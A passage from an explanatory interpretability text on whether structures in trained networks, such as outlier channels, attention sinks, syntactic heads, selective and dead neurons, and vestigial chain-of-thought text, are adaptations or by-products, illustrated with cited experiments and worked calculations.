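They first replaced the model's normalization with a version that treats all directions alike, but the extreme values remained. To test whether limited numerical precision was responsible, they then trained models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer read from or wrote to the residual stream. The rotated models learned as well as the baseline, but the kurtosis in their residual streams was almost exactly 3. The network therefore didn't need its privileged basis to reach the same loss, and they described the basis as a side effect of training.

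By elimination, they provisionally blamed Adam, the optimizer they had used. Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its path depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the first gradient on two weights is (1, 0.01). Ordinary gradient descent moves almost entirely along the first axis, while Adam moves diagonally because its first step is the same size for both weights. Rotating the coordinates by 45° leaves the loss surface unchanged, but the gradient becomes roughly (0.71, −0.70). Adam again takes equal-sized steps along both axes, which now combine into a step along the original first axis only. Ordinary gradient descent would take the same step in either set of coordinates.

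The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a more direct test. In it, a model with 12 million parameters trained on simple stories had no privileged basis when the optimizer was ordinary stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

Changing the optimizer was not enough in a larger model. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models using Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole instead of rescaling every weight separately. After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 1,819 with Adam and still 1,575 with Muon.

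Park and colleagues had kept Adam for the embeddings, and using Muon there too lowered excess kurtosis only to 361. They reduced it to 0.04 by keeping Adam for the embeddings, giving normalization a single scale for all channels, and adding trainable matrices next to the embeddings to spread large values across channels. Either of the last two changes alone left it at 67 or more. Average benchmark scores were nearly the same as with Adam (41.4 versus 41.5), and perplexity was slightly better (11.2 versus 11.4).

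They then trained a model with all these changes on a trillion tokens. The usual outliers never appeared, but the model still had attention sinks, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that sinks don't depend on spikes.

These results show how changing one factor at a time can mislead. Outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues changed the normalization but kept Adam, and when Park and colleagues changed the optimizer for most of the network but kept a separate scale for each channel. From either experiment alone, a reader might have concluded that the changed factor was irrelevant. More likely, each factor can produce outliers without the other, just as either of two backup units can keep a network working when the other is ablated. The comparison between the experiments is rough because the models differed in size and training.

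McClendon and colleagues studied what determines the size of a spike. In their experiments, the peak was roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so quadrupling the decay roughly halved the peak. Without weight decay, they saw no peak before training ended. In Pythia models, the raw gradients supporting the largest channels were much too weak to counteract weight decay, but they were strong enough after Adam rescaled them. This suggests that the optimizer helps maintain the spikes as well as align them with single channels.

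Which channels spiked also depended on the seed. The largest spike was in channel 207 in one run of the paper's smallest model and channel 263 in another. Three runs of Pythia-410m had no overlap between their top three channels. As with the frequencies in modular addition, the loss alone is unlikely to explain which channels a run ends up with.

McClendon and colleagues trained small models, from 51 million to 380 million parameters, and disturbed the spikes during training only in the smallest. They also studied the Pythia models, without retraining them. However, their finding on weight decay agrees in direction with a result from Sun and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, where removing weight decay roughly tripled the largest activation.

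### Necessary under one design, unnecessary under another

Ran-Milo's proof that sinks are necessary is consistent with the gated models, which have few sinks and the same perplexity as the baseline. The proof assumes a network in which softmax attention is the only way to produce an output. Within that design, every accurate solution to the task has a sink. Ran-Milo says explicitly that gated attention can avoid sinks.

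Like the triangular spaces at St Mark's, the sink is necessary only given an earlier design choice. The claim that a network has a sink because it reduces the loss is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a comparison network. The claim is probably true relative to a softmax network whose heads can't switch off, but the sink brings no measurable advantage over a gated network. A full explanation has to include both the engineers' decision to use softmax and what training did afterwards.

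Nobody has proved that a full language model needs sinks, even with softmax. Its feed-forward blocks might cancel unwanted output from a head, and predicting text is a very different task from averaging random vectors. In one of Sun and colleagues' runs, an ungated softmax model trained only on predictions at positions 2,048 to 6,144 reached a perplexity of 10.0 with a sink ratio of just 5.8%. This suggests that the number of sinks a softmax model needs depends heavily on what it has to predict. It doesn't show that a model trained on ordinary text could manage with so few, because the run changed which predictions counted towards the loss.

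### Testing a structure by redesign

A researcher can apply this method to another structure by identifying the design choice that is thought to make it necessary or possible, changing only that choice, and retraining. Adding a penalty to the loss can also suppress a structure, but it changes the training objective. A good experiment includes a control that adds similar machinery without the proposed substitute, such as the gate that stayed the same for every input.

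The researcher has to compare the loss and the structure together:

| Structure | Loss | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Disappears | Stays the same | The structure depends on the old design, and a low loss doesn't require it |
| Disappears | Rises | The structure was useful, or the new design is worse for another reason |
| Remains | Stays the same | This choice alone isn't responsible, but it may be one of several sufficient causes |
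| Remains | Rises | The change did some other damage |

In the first case, the researcher should also check whether something else in the new network does the original structure's job. If so, the original may still have been an adaptation; otherwise, it is more likely to have been a by-product. In the third case, the researcher should next change the suspected causes in pairs, since Park and colleagues eliminated the outliers only by combining changes.

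A claim that two designs reach "the same loss" also needs a margin of error. At a perplexity of about 10, a difference of 0.1 in perplexity is about 0.01 nats of loss, which is 20 times the imaginary French neuron's overall effect of 0.0005 nats. Sun and colleagues report one perplexity per design, with no range across seeds, so their results rule out a large benefit from spikes but not a small one.

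A design that works in small models may also fail in larger ones. Softpick is a replacement for softmax that lets attention weights be exactly zero and doesn't require them to add up to one. Sood, Singh and Bansal (2026), in *Underscoring the Problem*, report that Softpick eliminates sinks in small models at a similar training loss, but that its advantages fade as models grow. In their test of retrieving a number hidden in a text of about 1,024 tokens, a Softpick model with 130 million parameters succeeded 99.8% of the time, while one with 230 million never did.

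They also trained a version with the same attention formula but a different gradient calculation. At 230 million parameters, this version retrieved the number every time, although both versions had a training loss of about 2.75. They trained only one model of each version at each size, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Even so, researchers who remove a structure should test specific abilities as well as average loss, because two models with the same loss can differ completely on a task that is rare in the training data.

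## Changing the training run to test why a structure formed

Redesigning a network shows which structures depend on its design. Researchers can also keep the design and change the training to test whether a structure formed because of what it does. They can penalise the structure, reward it, or remove the data that make it useful.

Ablating a finished network measures only a component's present use, which can change during training, so it can't show why the component formed. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) followed fixed sets of copying heads through the training of two language models with 160 million parameters. In both models the heads were harmful early on, and in one of them they later became useful. Someone who ablated them only at the end of that run would find that they help and might conclude that they formed because they help. The early measurement doesn't show why they formed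 either, since it covers only their effect at that time.

### What each change can show

| Change to the training | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress the structure throughout | Loss stays the same | Training can reach that loss without the structure |
| Suppress the structure throughout | Loss rises | The structure helps, or the penalty damages something else |
| Suppress it for a limited period | Only early suppression does lasting damage | The structure, or something tied to it, matters for learning at that stage |
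| Promote it | Loss falls | Ordinary training produces too little of it, or produces it too late |
| Promote it | Loss rises | The usual amount was enough, or the extra displaced something useful |
| Remove the data that call for it | The structure doesn't form | Its usefulness on those data helped to produce it |
| Remove the data that call for it | The structure forms anyway | It is a by-product, or other data also call for it |

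Suppressing or promoting a structure shows how it affects the loss, but an origin claim says that the structure formed because of that effect. The most direct test of such a claim is to remove the benefit and see whether the structure still forms.

Researchers can easily misread a rise in loss when they suppress a structure. In the earlier two-output network, B's response to the input is only a by-product of training A. If a researcher who doesn't know this suppresses B by adding a penalty of B² to the loss, while keeping the 0.7 that links B to the hidden unit fixed, training settles at w ≈ 0.51 instead of 1, and the loss on A rises from 0 to 0.12. The researcher might conclude that the network needs B, but the loss on A rises only because the penalty holds back the weight that B shares with A.

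An unchanged loss is easier to interpret, as long as the penalty removed the structure and the network didn't rebuild it in a form the penalty misses.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

BERT learns by filling in words that the trainers have hidden. Some of its attention heads link words by grammatical relation, and Saphra doubted that pruning these heads could show what they were for. She and her co-authors tested the question by changing the training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT with this objective:

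L = L_words + λ Σ γ(i, j)

L_words is the ordinary loss on the hidden words, and the sum covers every pair of grammatically linked words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight that any head gives from word i to word j, plus the largest from j to i. For example, if the strongest attention from "old" to "house" is 0.8 and the strongest from "house" to "old" is 0.4, γ is 1.2. Training suppresses the structure when λ is positive and promotes it when λ is negative. With λ at 0.001, a passage with 400 pairs that each have a γ of 1.2 adds 0.48 to the objective.

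The team measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model is right if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. GLUE, the other test in the table, averages scores on language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning. The table gives means and standard errors over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

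| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.74 ± 0.01 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 ± 0.01 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 0.69 ± 0.02 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 ± 0.01 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.74 ± 0.00 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training raised the loss by 0.25 and lowered the grammar score by 0.07. The drop in the grammar score is only about twice its standard error, but the timing supports it. In ordinary runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. When the team shifted when the structure formed, the jump still came after it. When they suppressed the structure, there was no clear jump.

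Chen and colleagues call the structure necessary for handling complex grammar, which is a little too strong. The model still scored 0.17 above chance with the structure suppressed, compared with 0.24 for the ordinary model, so about 70% of the measured ability remained. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost.

Promoting the structure did not improve the grammar score, and it made the loss much higher. Perhaps a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention to handle grammar, and more doesn't help. If ordinary BERT models all have enough, that would also explain the lack of correlation across the 25 seeds. In the 2024 talk *Misleading Endpoints*, Chen similarly concluded that a structure can be uncorrelated with performance at the end of training and still have shaped what the model learned at the beginning.

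The short suppression gave the lowest loss of all, but the model still developed syntactic attention, which formed sooner and more strongly than usual once the penalty stopped. The team thinks the model had first learned a competing strategy that relied more on distant words. When the structure was suppressed throughout training, the loss began to drop steeply at about 6,000 steps, and predictions that used long stretches of context improved before those that used short ones. Stopping the penalty around that time gave the worst results of any stopping point the team tried.

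The advantage of 0.02 in the loss is also probably exaggerated, because the team picked 3,000 steps for having the lowest loss among the periods they tested. In longer runs, the advantage was no longer statistically significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that early syntactic attention holds a model back permanently.

A more serious difficulty is that the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general, because grammatically linked words are often next to each other. Attention in the suppressed models did depend less on distance, so part of the rise in loss may come from losing ordinary local information. Chen and colleagues accept that the penalty may have acted on something closely associated with the structure they measured. A good control would penalise attention between grammatically unrelated words that are equally far apart. If the loss rose just as much,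 grammar would explain little of the original rise.

### Selective neurons in image classifiers

The results were quite different for neurons that respond mainly to one class of picture. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured each neuron's selectivity as

(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers multiplied the network's average selectivity by a number and added the result to the loss. The number set whether training discouraged or encouraged selectivity, and how strongly. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

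| Network and pictures | Selectivity divided by | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | Rises from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | No detectable change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 20 | Falls by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 5 | Falls by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 10 | Falls by about 1% |

Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, even the weakest encouragement lowered accuracy somewhat, and the strongest cut it to about 25%.

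The penalty applied to individual neurons, so the networks might have kept the selectivity in combinations of neurons instead. For example, rather than using one neuron for cats and another for dogs, a network could use one for the sum of the two signals and another for the difference. Neither neuron would look very selective, but a later layer could easily recover both classes. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of neurons with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks had not simply moved their selectivity into such combinations.

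These results are strong evidence against the claim that a classifier has so many selective neurons because good performance requires them. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the neurons formed because they lowered the training loss, since accuracy was measured on new pictures. A mild penalty often improves performance on new data by making the training data harder to memorise. Selectivity could therefore lower the training loss and still reduce accuracy on new pictures. Gould and Lewontin called this kind of case selection without adaptation.

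A follow-up found that the penalty's effect depends heavily on when it starts. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) studied ResNet-50, a larger network, on the full ImageNet dataset. Selectivity in its early and middle layers rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then fell over the next few. A strong penalty on these layers from the start of training lowered both training and test accuracy, but the same penalty did almost no harm if it started after one epoch or later. Ablating selective neurons also did more damage in the early epochs than at the end of training.

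Ranadive and colleagues conclude that selective neurons are necessary early in training and that those in the finished network's early and middle layers are a vestige. The claim about the finished network is well supported, at least as a claim about present use. The claim about early training depends on how much of the damage came from losing selectivity rather than from the penalty itself, which was very strong. It multiplied average selectivity by 20, so an average of 0.4 would add 8 to the objective, while a network that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a loss of only 6.9. At the start of training, when the network has learned nothing, a penalty of that size could easily outweigh the training signal from the images.

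Two of their other results make this worry more serious. A penalty one-twentieth as strong made little difference even when applied from the first epoch, and strongly encouraging selectivity during the first four epochs also did a lot of damage. The early period may be fragile in general, which researchers could test by applying an equally strong penalty to some unrelated property at the same point in training. The network did recover when the team removed the penalty after the first few epochs, but this took more than 20 epochs.

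The explanation that selective neurons exist because they help the network is therefore plausible for the first epoch but mostly wrong for the early and middle layers of the finished network. The last layers, however, stayed selective throughout training, and ablating their selective neurons did more damage than ablating random ones.

### Dividing the fall in loss among the weights

Instead of interfering with a run, researchers can record it and work out which weights were responsible for the fall in loss. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, call this loss change allocation. At each step, they multiply every weight's gradient by the distance the weight moves:

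change in L ≈ Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ) · Δwᵢ

A negative product means the weight helped lower the loss. The gradient has to come from the whole training set, because training estimates each step from a small batch of examples and so can move a weight in the wrong direction.

Suppose a model has weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, and its loss is (w₁ − 2)² + (w₂ − 1)², which equals 5. An unrepresentative batch then makes training add 0.5 to w₁, which lowers the loss, and 0.1 to w₂, which raises it.

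| Weight | Gradient | Movement | Gradient × movement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | −4 | +0.5 | −2.00 | −1.75 |
| w₂ | +2 | +0.1 | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Total | | | −1.80 | −1.54 |

The new loss is 3.46, so the true change is −1.54. The simple product overstates the fall because the gradient on w₁ shrinks as the weight moves. The correction averages the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, counting the middle one four times. Over complete training runs, the uncorrected method overstated the total fall in loss by 75% to more than 4,000%, while the corrected totals were within 0.3% of the actual fall.

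In an average step, only 50% to 58% of the weights helped lower the loss, depending on the network and optimizer. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, the first and last layers raised the loss overall, consistently across ten runs, while the other layers lowered it. But every layer helped lower the loss in two simpler networks that Lan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits.

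Freezing the last layer, one of the two harmful layers, at its random starting weights gave a lower final loss. Freezing the first layer, the other harmful one, brought no improvement because the neighbouring layers then contributed less. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes elsewhere. When they adjusted its momentum so that its updates relied on more recent gradients, it began to help, but the neighbouring layers began to hurt.

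A weight's share of the credit therefore depends on what the other weights were doing, and it doesn't show what would have happened without that weight. The method also doesn't divide a weight's credit among the weight's effects. In the two-output network, it gives w credit for the entire fall in loss, but w drives both A and B, so we still need the chain rule or an experiment to find out which response was responsible.

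Loss change allocation is more useful for challenging a claim about why a component formed than for proving one. If changes to a component's weights raised the loss on balance while it was forming, the claim that it formed because it lowered the loss is hard to defend. I wouldn't treat a single run as decisive, though, because helpful and harmful weight changes are so evenly balanced.

### Tracing a head to its training data

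The closest researchers can get to removing a component's benefit is to find and remove the training examples on which it is useful. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this for induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*. When a token has appeared earlier in a text, an induction head attends to whatever followed it last time and makes that continuation more likely. Other researchers have instead clamped parts of these heads' activity during training.

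Their method estimates how much one training example strengthens one head. It works roughly like loss change allocation, but with a score for the head's behaviour instead of the loss. Suppose an example would move two of the head's weights by 0.2 and −0.1, and the score rises by 3 and 1 for each unit increase in those weights. The estimated influence is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The full method also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

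The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, computer code and nonsense strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Examples that influenced one induction head tended to influence the others too, but had much less effect on other kinds of head.

The team then retrained Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters through the period in which the heads form. Ignoring the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads or held them back. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen examples had little effect.

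This is good evidence that repetition in the data helps to build induction heads, and the method adds no penalty that could itself cause damage. But the paper goes too far in calling the deleted examples necessary. The heads eventually became about as strong in every version, and they kept growing during the period in which they usually form even when the team ignored a random 95% of the examples. Repeated phrases are so common in ordinary text that removing the most repetitive passages leaves plenty of others. The deletions therefore changed how quickly the heads formed but didn't remove the reason for having them.

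The models' ability to use earlier text also rose and fell with the strength of the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan treat this as direct causal evidence that the heads support that ability, though they concede that something else may be involved. The data are an obvious candidate, since repetitive text could teach a model to use its context through several components at once. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change the data while preventing the heads from forming.

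### The cost of retraining

A study with ordinary, suppressed, promoted and briefly suppressed versions, each with three seeds, needs 12 training runs. This is affordable for a small model but too expensive for most large ones. Chen, Luo and Pan traced influential examples in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but they couldn't check whether those examples had the predicted effect because fully retraining the models was too expensive.

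Researchers can save money by starting from a public checkpoint and rerunning only the part of training in which the structure forms. But they have to know in advance when that part occurs, and they can't undo anything the model learned before the checkpoint.

The other way to save money is to experiment on a small model and assume that the result carries over. Chen, Luo and Pan found some support for this assumption. They used a language model to write artificial training text based on the patterns that had most influenced the 14-million-parameter model. Adding this text raised the induction score of the 160-million-parameter model from 0.508 to 0.558 by the end of the retrained period, while text based on the larger model's own patterns raised it only to 0.521. The result carried over to a model about 11 times bigger, but Llama 3.1 405B, in which most heads form attention sinks, is about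 2,500 times bigger than that model.

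## Structures that no longer do anything

Ablating a component of a trained network sometimes has no measurable effect on the loss. This result doesn't show that the component is vestigial, because a vestige must once have been useful, and ablating the finished network provides no evidence of that.

### Four ways to have no effect

| The component | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never did anything | Ablate it at every saved checkpoint | The loss never rises |
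| Is a vestige | Ablate it at every saved checkpoint | The loss rises at early checkpoints but not at late ones |
| Is redundant, because others can do its work | Ablate the likely backups, with and without it | The loss is higher when it is missing too |
| Matters only on rare inputs | Find inputs that activate it, and ablate it on those | The loss rises on those inputs |

It makes sense to look for backups (the self-repair problem) and rare inputs before calling a component useless. To find rare inputs, researchers can run more text through the network, especially unusual text, which shows whether real inputs activate the component. They can also adjust an artificial input to raise the component's activity, which shows whether any input could activate it, although the training data may contain nothing like that input.

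Ablation across checkpoints can miss a short period of usefulness. The selective neurons that Ranadive and colleagues studied in ResNet-50 seemed to matter mostly during the first epoch. Someone who saved a checkpoint every ten epochs would probably have concluded that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers never did much.

### Why useless parts persist

Suppose a neuron computes a = ReLU(w·x + b) and passes v·a to the next layer. If w·x + b is negative for every input in the training data, a is always zero, so changing v doesn't affect the network's output on that data. Small changes to w or b don't affect it either, because the ReLU still outputs zero. All these weights therefore have zero gradient, and only weight decay can shrink them.

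AdamW, a common version of Adam, applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Each step multiplies a weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the strength of the decay. A weight with no gradient halves after ln 2/(ηλ) steps:

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Steps to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,105 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 6,931 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 693 |
| Any | 0 | Never |

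Training can end before weight decay has erased a silent neuron's weights. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate that peaked at 0.001 and then declined along a cosine curve. If the rate fell to zero, it averaged about half its peak. The weights of a neuron that was silent from the first step would then still be at about 22% of their starting size after the 30,000 steps used for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

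Shrinking an inactive neuron's weights doesn't necessarily make it fire, because halving both w and b leaves the sign of w·x + b unchanged. If b is exempt from weight decay, however, shrinking w alone can make the neuron fire. For example, if the maximum of w·x is −3 and b is 1, halving w twice raises that maximum to −0.75, so w·x + b can reach 0.25, which makes the neuron fire. An inactive neuron can also start firing when earlier layers change its inputs.

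### Silent neurons

In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis counted silent neurons in OPT, a family of language models with ReLU neurons and 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They used more than 20 million tokens of text, including Wikipedia, computer code, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of the neurons never fired. The silent neurons were in the first half of the network.

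Voita and colleagues acknowledge that some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their sample. If a neuron is silent on N randomly chosen tokens, we can be 95% confident that it fires on fewer than about 3/N of all tokens. For 20 million tokens, that limit is 1 in 6.7 million, so the neuron could still fire up to about 15,000 times in a training run of 100 billion tokens. They also found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text, which a test that skipped the openings of documents would have counted as dead.

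"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" suggests that early layers mostly detect words and short phrases, and that a large model has more than enough neurons for this. That may explain why so many neurons are silent, but the study looked only at finished models, so we can't tell whether the silent ones were ever useful. They can fairly be called "dead", but calling them "vestigial" would require evidence that they did something earlier in training.

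Newer models often have fewer dead neurons. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently low counts in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and higher ones in the early layers of Phi-2 and the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT. The paper suggests that the first three have few because they use SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. For an input of −5, SiLU outputs −0.033 and has a slope of about −0.027, while ReLU's output and slope are both zero. A SiLU neuron can therefore still receive a small gradient when a ReLU neuron would receive none. But SiLU almost never outputs exactly zero, so any count of dead SiLU neurons depends on how small an output the researcher treats as zero.

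Most of a network's activations can be zero even if it has no dead neurons, meaning neurons that never fire. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of feed-forward activations were zero in Nemotron-H-8B, a recent model that uses squared ReLU. That average would be the same if every neuron fired on 7% of tokens or if 93% of the neurons never fired and the rest always fired.

Cetin and colleagues went back to ReLU and added an L1 penalty on the neurons' activity to reduce the computation needed to run their models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, one setting of the penalty cut the average number of active neurons per token in each layer from 911 to 29, out of 5,632, and raised the loss slightly, from 2.255 to 2.297. At the strength they recommend, more than 30% of the neurons were inactive. The penalty pushes a neuron's activity down to zero, and a neuron that outputs zero on all the data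 then has no gradient to bring it back. However, they counted a neuron as inactive if it output zero throughout one training step of about a million tokens, which is a much weaker test than Voita and colleagues used.

Researchers who train sparse autoencoders have the same problem with latents that never activate. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that rare features often look dead in a single batch. The paper uses windows of 10,000 training steps, or 10 to 50 million tokens, and measures a recovery rate, the fraction of latents silent in one window that activate in the next. Those latents could have been rare all along, or training could have revived them. Running both windows of text through a frozen copy of the autoencoder would distinguish these cases.

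### Layers that can be removed

Whole layers can also look useless. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers from several language models. They chose blocks whose output pointed in nearly the same direction as their input, then fine-tuned the shortened models slightly to repair the damage. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, stayed fairly flat until they had removed 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B or about 20% in Qwen models, then fell sharply to the level of random guessing.

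The removed layers do have a present use, although it is small for their size. In the largest Llama 2 model, scores on school mathematics problems and on a test of common-sense reasoning began to fall as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. The loss on ordinary text also rose steadily with the number removed, even after fine-tuning to repair the network. The original network may have relied on these layers more than the results suggest, because fine-tuning can teach a network to do without them.

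In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) trace the weakness of deep layers to where a network applies normalization. Most modern language models use Pre-LN, which normalizes the input to each block and then adds the block's output to the residual stream. The stream keeps growing, while each block's output stays roughly the same size. Suppose every block adds a vector of length 1 in an independent direction. After 4 blocks the stream has length 2, so the next block adds a vector half as long as the stream. After 64 blocks the stream has length 8, and the next vector is only an eighth as long. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) had already described this effect.

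To test the explanation, Sun, Song and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in their normalization. In the Pre-LN model, removing almost any single layer after the first made little difference to accuracy on a science test. In the Post-LN model, which normalizes after each addition, only the early layers could be removed with little effect. This is good evidence that normalization affects which layers matter, though models this small probably score too low on such a test for a missing layer to show clearly.

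The proposed remedy divides the normalized input to layer ℓ by √ℓ, which slows the growth of the stream. Sun, Song and colleagues report that this lowers the loss in models of up to 7 billion parameters. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that the remedy did not clearly increase models' use of their later layers on any of three measures. Adding layers gradually during training did increase that use, with or without the remedy. So Pre-LN may be only part of the reason that deep layers contribute little.

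Extra layers may also repeat the kind of work that earlier ones do. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped one layer at a time and measured the effect on later ones. Nearly all the layers mattered for predicting the current token, but those in the second half hardly depended on each other. The paper also matched the layers of a shallow model with those of a deeper one and found that they lined up in order, as if the deeper model had spread the same computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 models underused their depth at every size it tested, and on harder tasks too.

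For now, "underused" describes the deep layers better than "vestigial", because none of this suggests that they were once more useful. If anything, *Mix-LN* (2024) suggests they weren't, since it found that the later layers of a Pre-LN model already had smaller gradients than the early ones at the beginning of training. The obvious way to test this is to remove the same layers at a series of checkpoints, as Gromov and colleagues also suggest.

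### Heads that are usually off

Many attention heads produce almost no output on a given text, often because they attend to a sink. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 12 ways of identifying such heads in 14 models. On average, they could set more than 12% of the heads to zero while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original.

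The best way to find inactive heads was usually to measure the size of each head's output relative to the other heads in its layer. Looking only for heads that attend to the first token missed many inactive ones, since a head can also output almost nothing by attending to several tokens with tiny value vectors.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose a new set of heads for every input, so these heads couldn't be permanently deleted. Suppose a model has 100 heads and 12 are inactive on each question. If they are always the same 12, those heads may be useless, but if they differ from question to question, every head may be useful somewhere. The paper cites earlier work by Guo and colleagues on Llama 2 7B, in which whether removing an individual head changed the loss could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. Someone who tested only on Wikipedia could easily conclude that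 a working head does nothing.

The 2026 experiments with gated attention support this reading, since most sinks disappeared once heads had another way to switch off. Being inactive on most inputs is therefore probably part of how many heads normally work.

### A vestige during its removal

The best-documented vestige is the set of memorised answers that a small transformer loses after learning modular addition. Nanda and colleagues tracked these answers separately from the rotation circuit that replaces them. They measured the circuit alone by keeping only the frequencies it uses, and measured the memorised answers by removing those frequencies and calculating the loss on the training examples.

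| Epochs | Loss on training examples | Loss without the circuit | Loss with only the circuit | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Most claims about vestiges lack this kind of evidence of earlier use. The training loss fell during the first 1,400 epochs even though the circuit contributed nothing, so the memorised answers must have been responsible. Later the circuit could do the same job, and what remained of the memorised answers mainly interfered with predictions on new examples. Training removed that remainder in the clean-up phase, when the total size of the weights also dropped sharply.

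The memorised answers may never have become completely useless. Extra confidence in a correct answer always lowers the training loss a little, so deleting the memorised answers could raise it very slightly. They are a vestige only if we count the weight decay penalty as part of what training minimises, because they then add more to the penalty than they take off the loss.

Weight decay also removes these structures. Once the training loss is close to zero, the gradient barely changes the weights, and without decay the memorised answers can remain indefinitely. This may be why Ding and colleagues' networks failed to generalise without decay. *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (2024) found that a low decay of 0.1 delayed the change from memorising to generalising, as you'd expect if weights that the gradient doesn't maintain take ten times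 as long to halve as they do with a decay of 1.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same clean-up in networks that learned group operations, a class that includes modular addition. However, the speed of the change doesn't depend on decay alone. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have also produced or eliminated the long delay before generalisation by changing the size of the starting weights.

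### Leftover text in chains of thought

Many recent language models write a chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In the forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Biddulph (2025) argues that much of the chain of thought is left over from this training and no longer helps the model reach its answer.

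A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a certain sentence appears in a fraction p of a model's responses to one prompt. The average reward is R₁ with the sentence and R₀ without it. The average push that training gives the sentence (on the log-odds of its appearing) is

p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₀)

Suppose a model judges loan applications and earns a reward of 1 for approving Canadians. At first it mentions the applicant's nationality in 10% of responses. It approves 90% of Canadians when it mentions nationality and 50% when it doesn't, so the push is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036, and the mention becomes more common. Later the model learns to approve every Canadian without mentioning nationality. The average rewards with and without the mention, R₁ and R₀, are then both 1, and the push is zero. If 60% of responses mention nationality by then, the reward does nothing to reduce that share.

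Biddulph says that training reinforces text that correlates with high reward, even if the text doesn't cause it. I think this needs a qualification. Given the same prompt and the same preceding words, the model's later output can depend on a sentence only through its words, so if responses with the sentence reliably earn more reward, the sentence must be affecting the answer. Text that has no effect can still spread by chance in a small sample of responses, or because training makes it more likely in situations where it helps and this carries over to others. But text that spread by chance was never useful, so it isn't a vestige.

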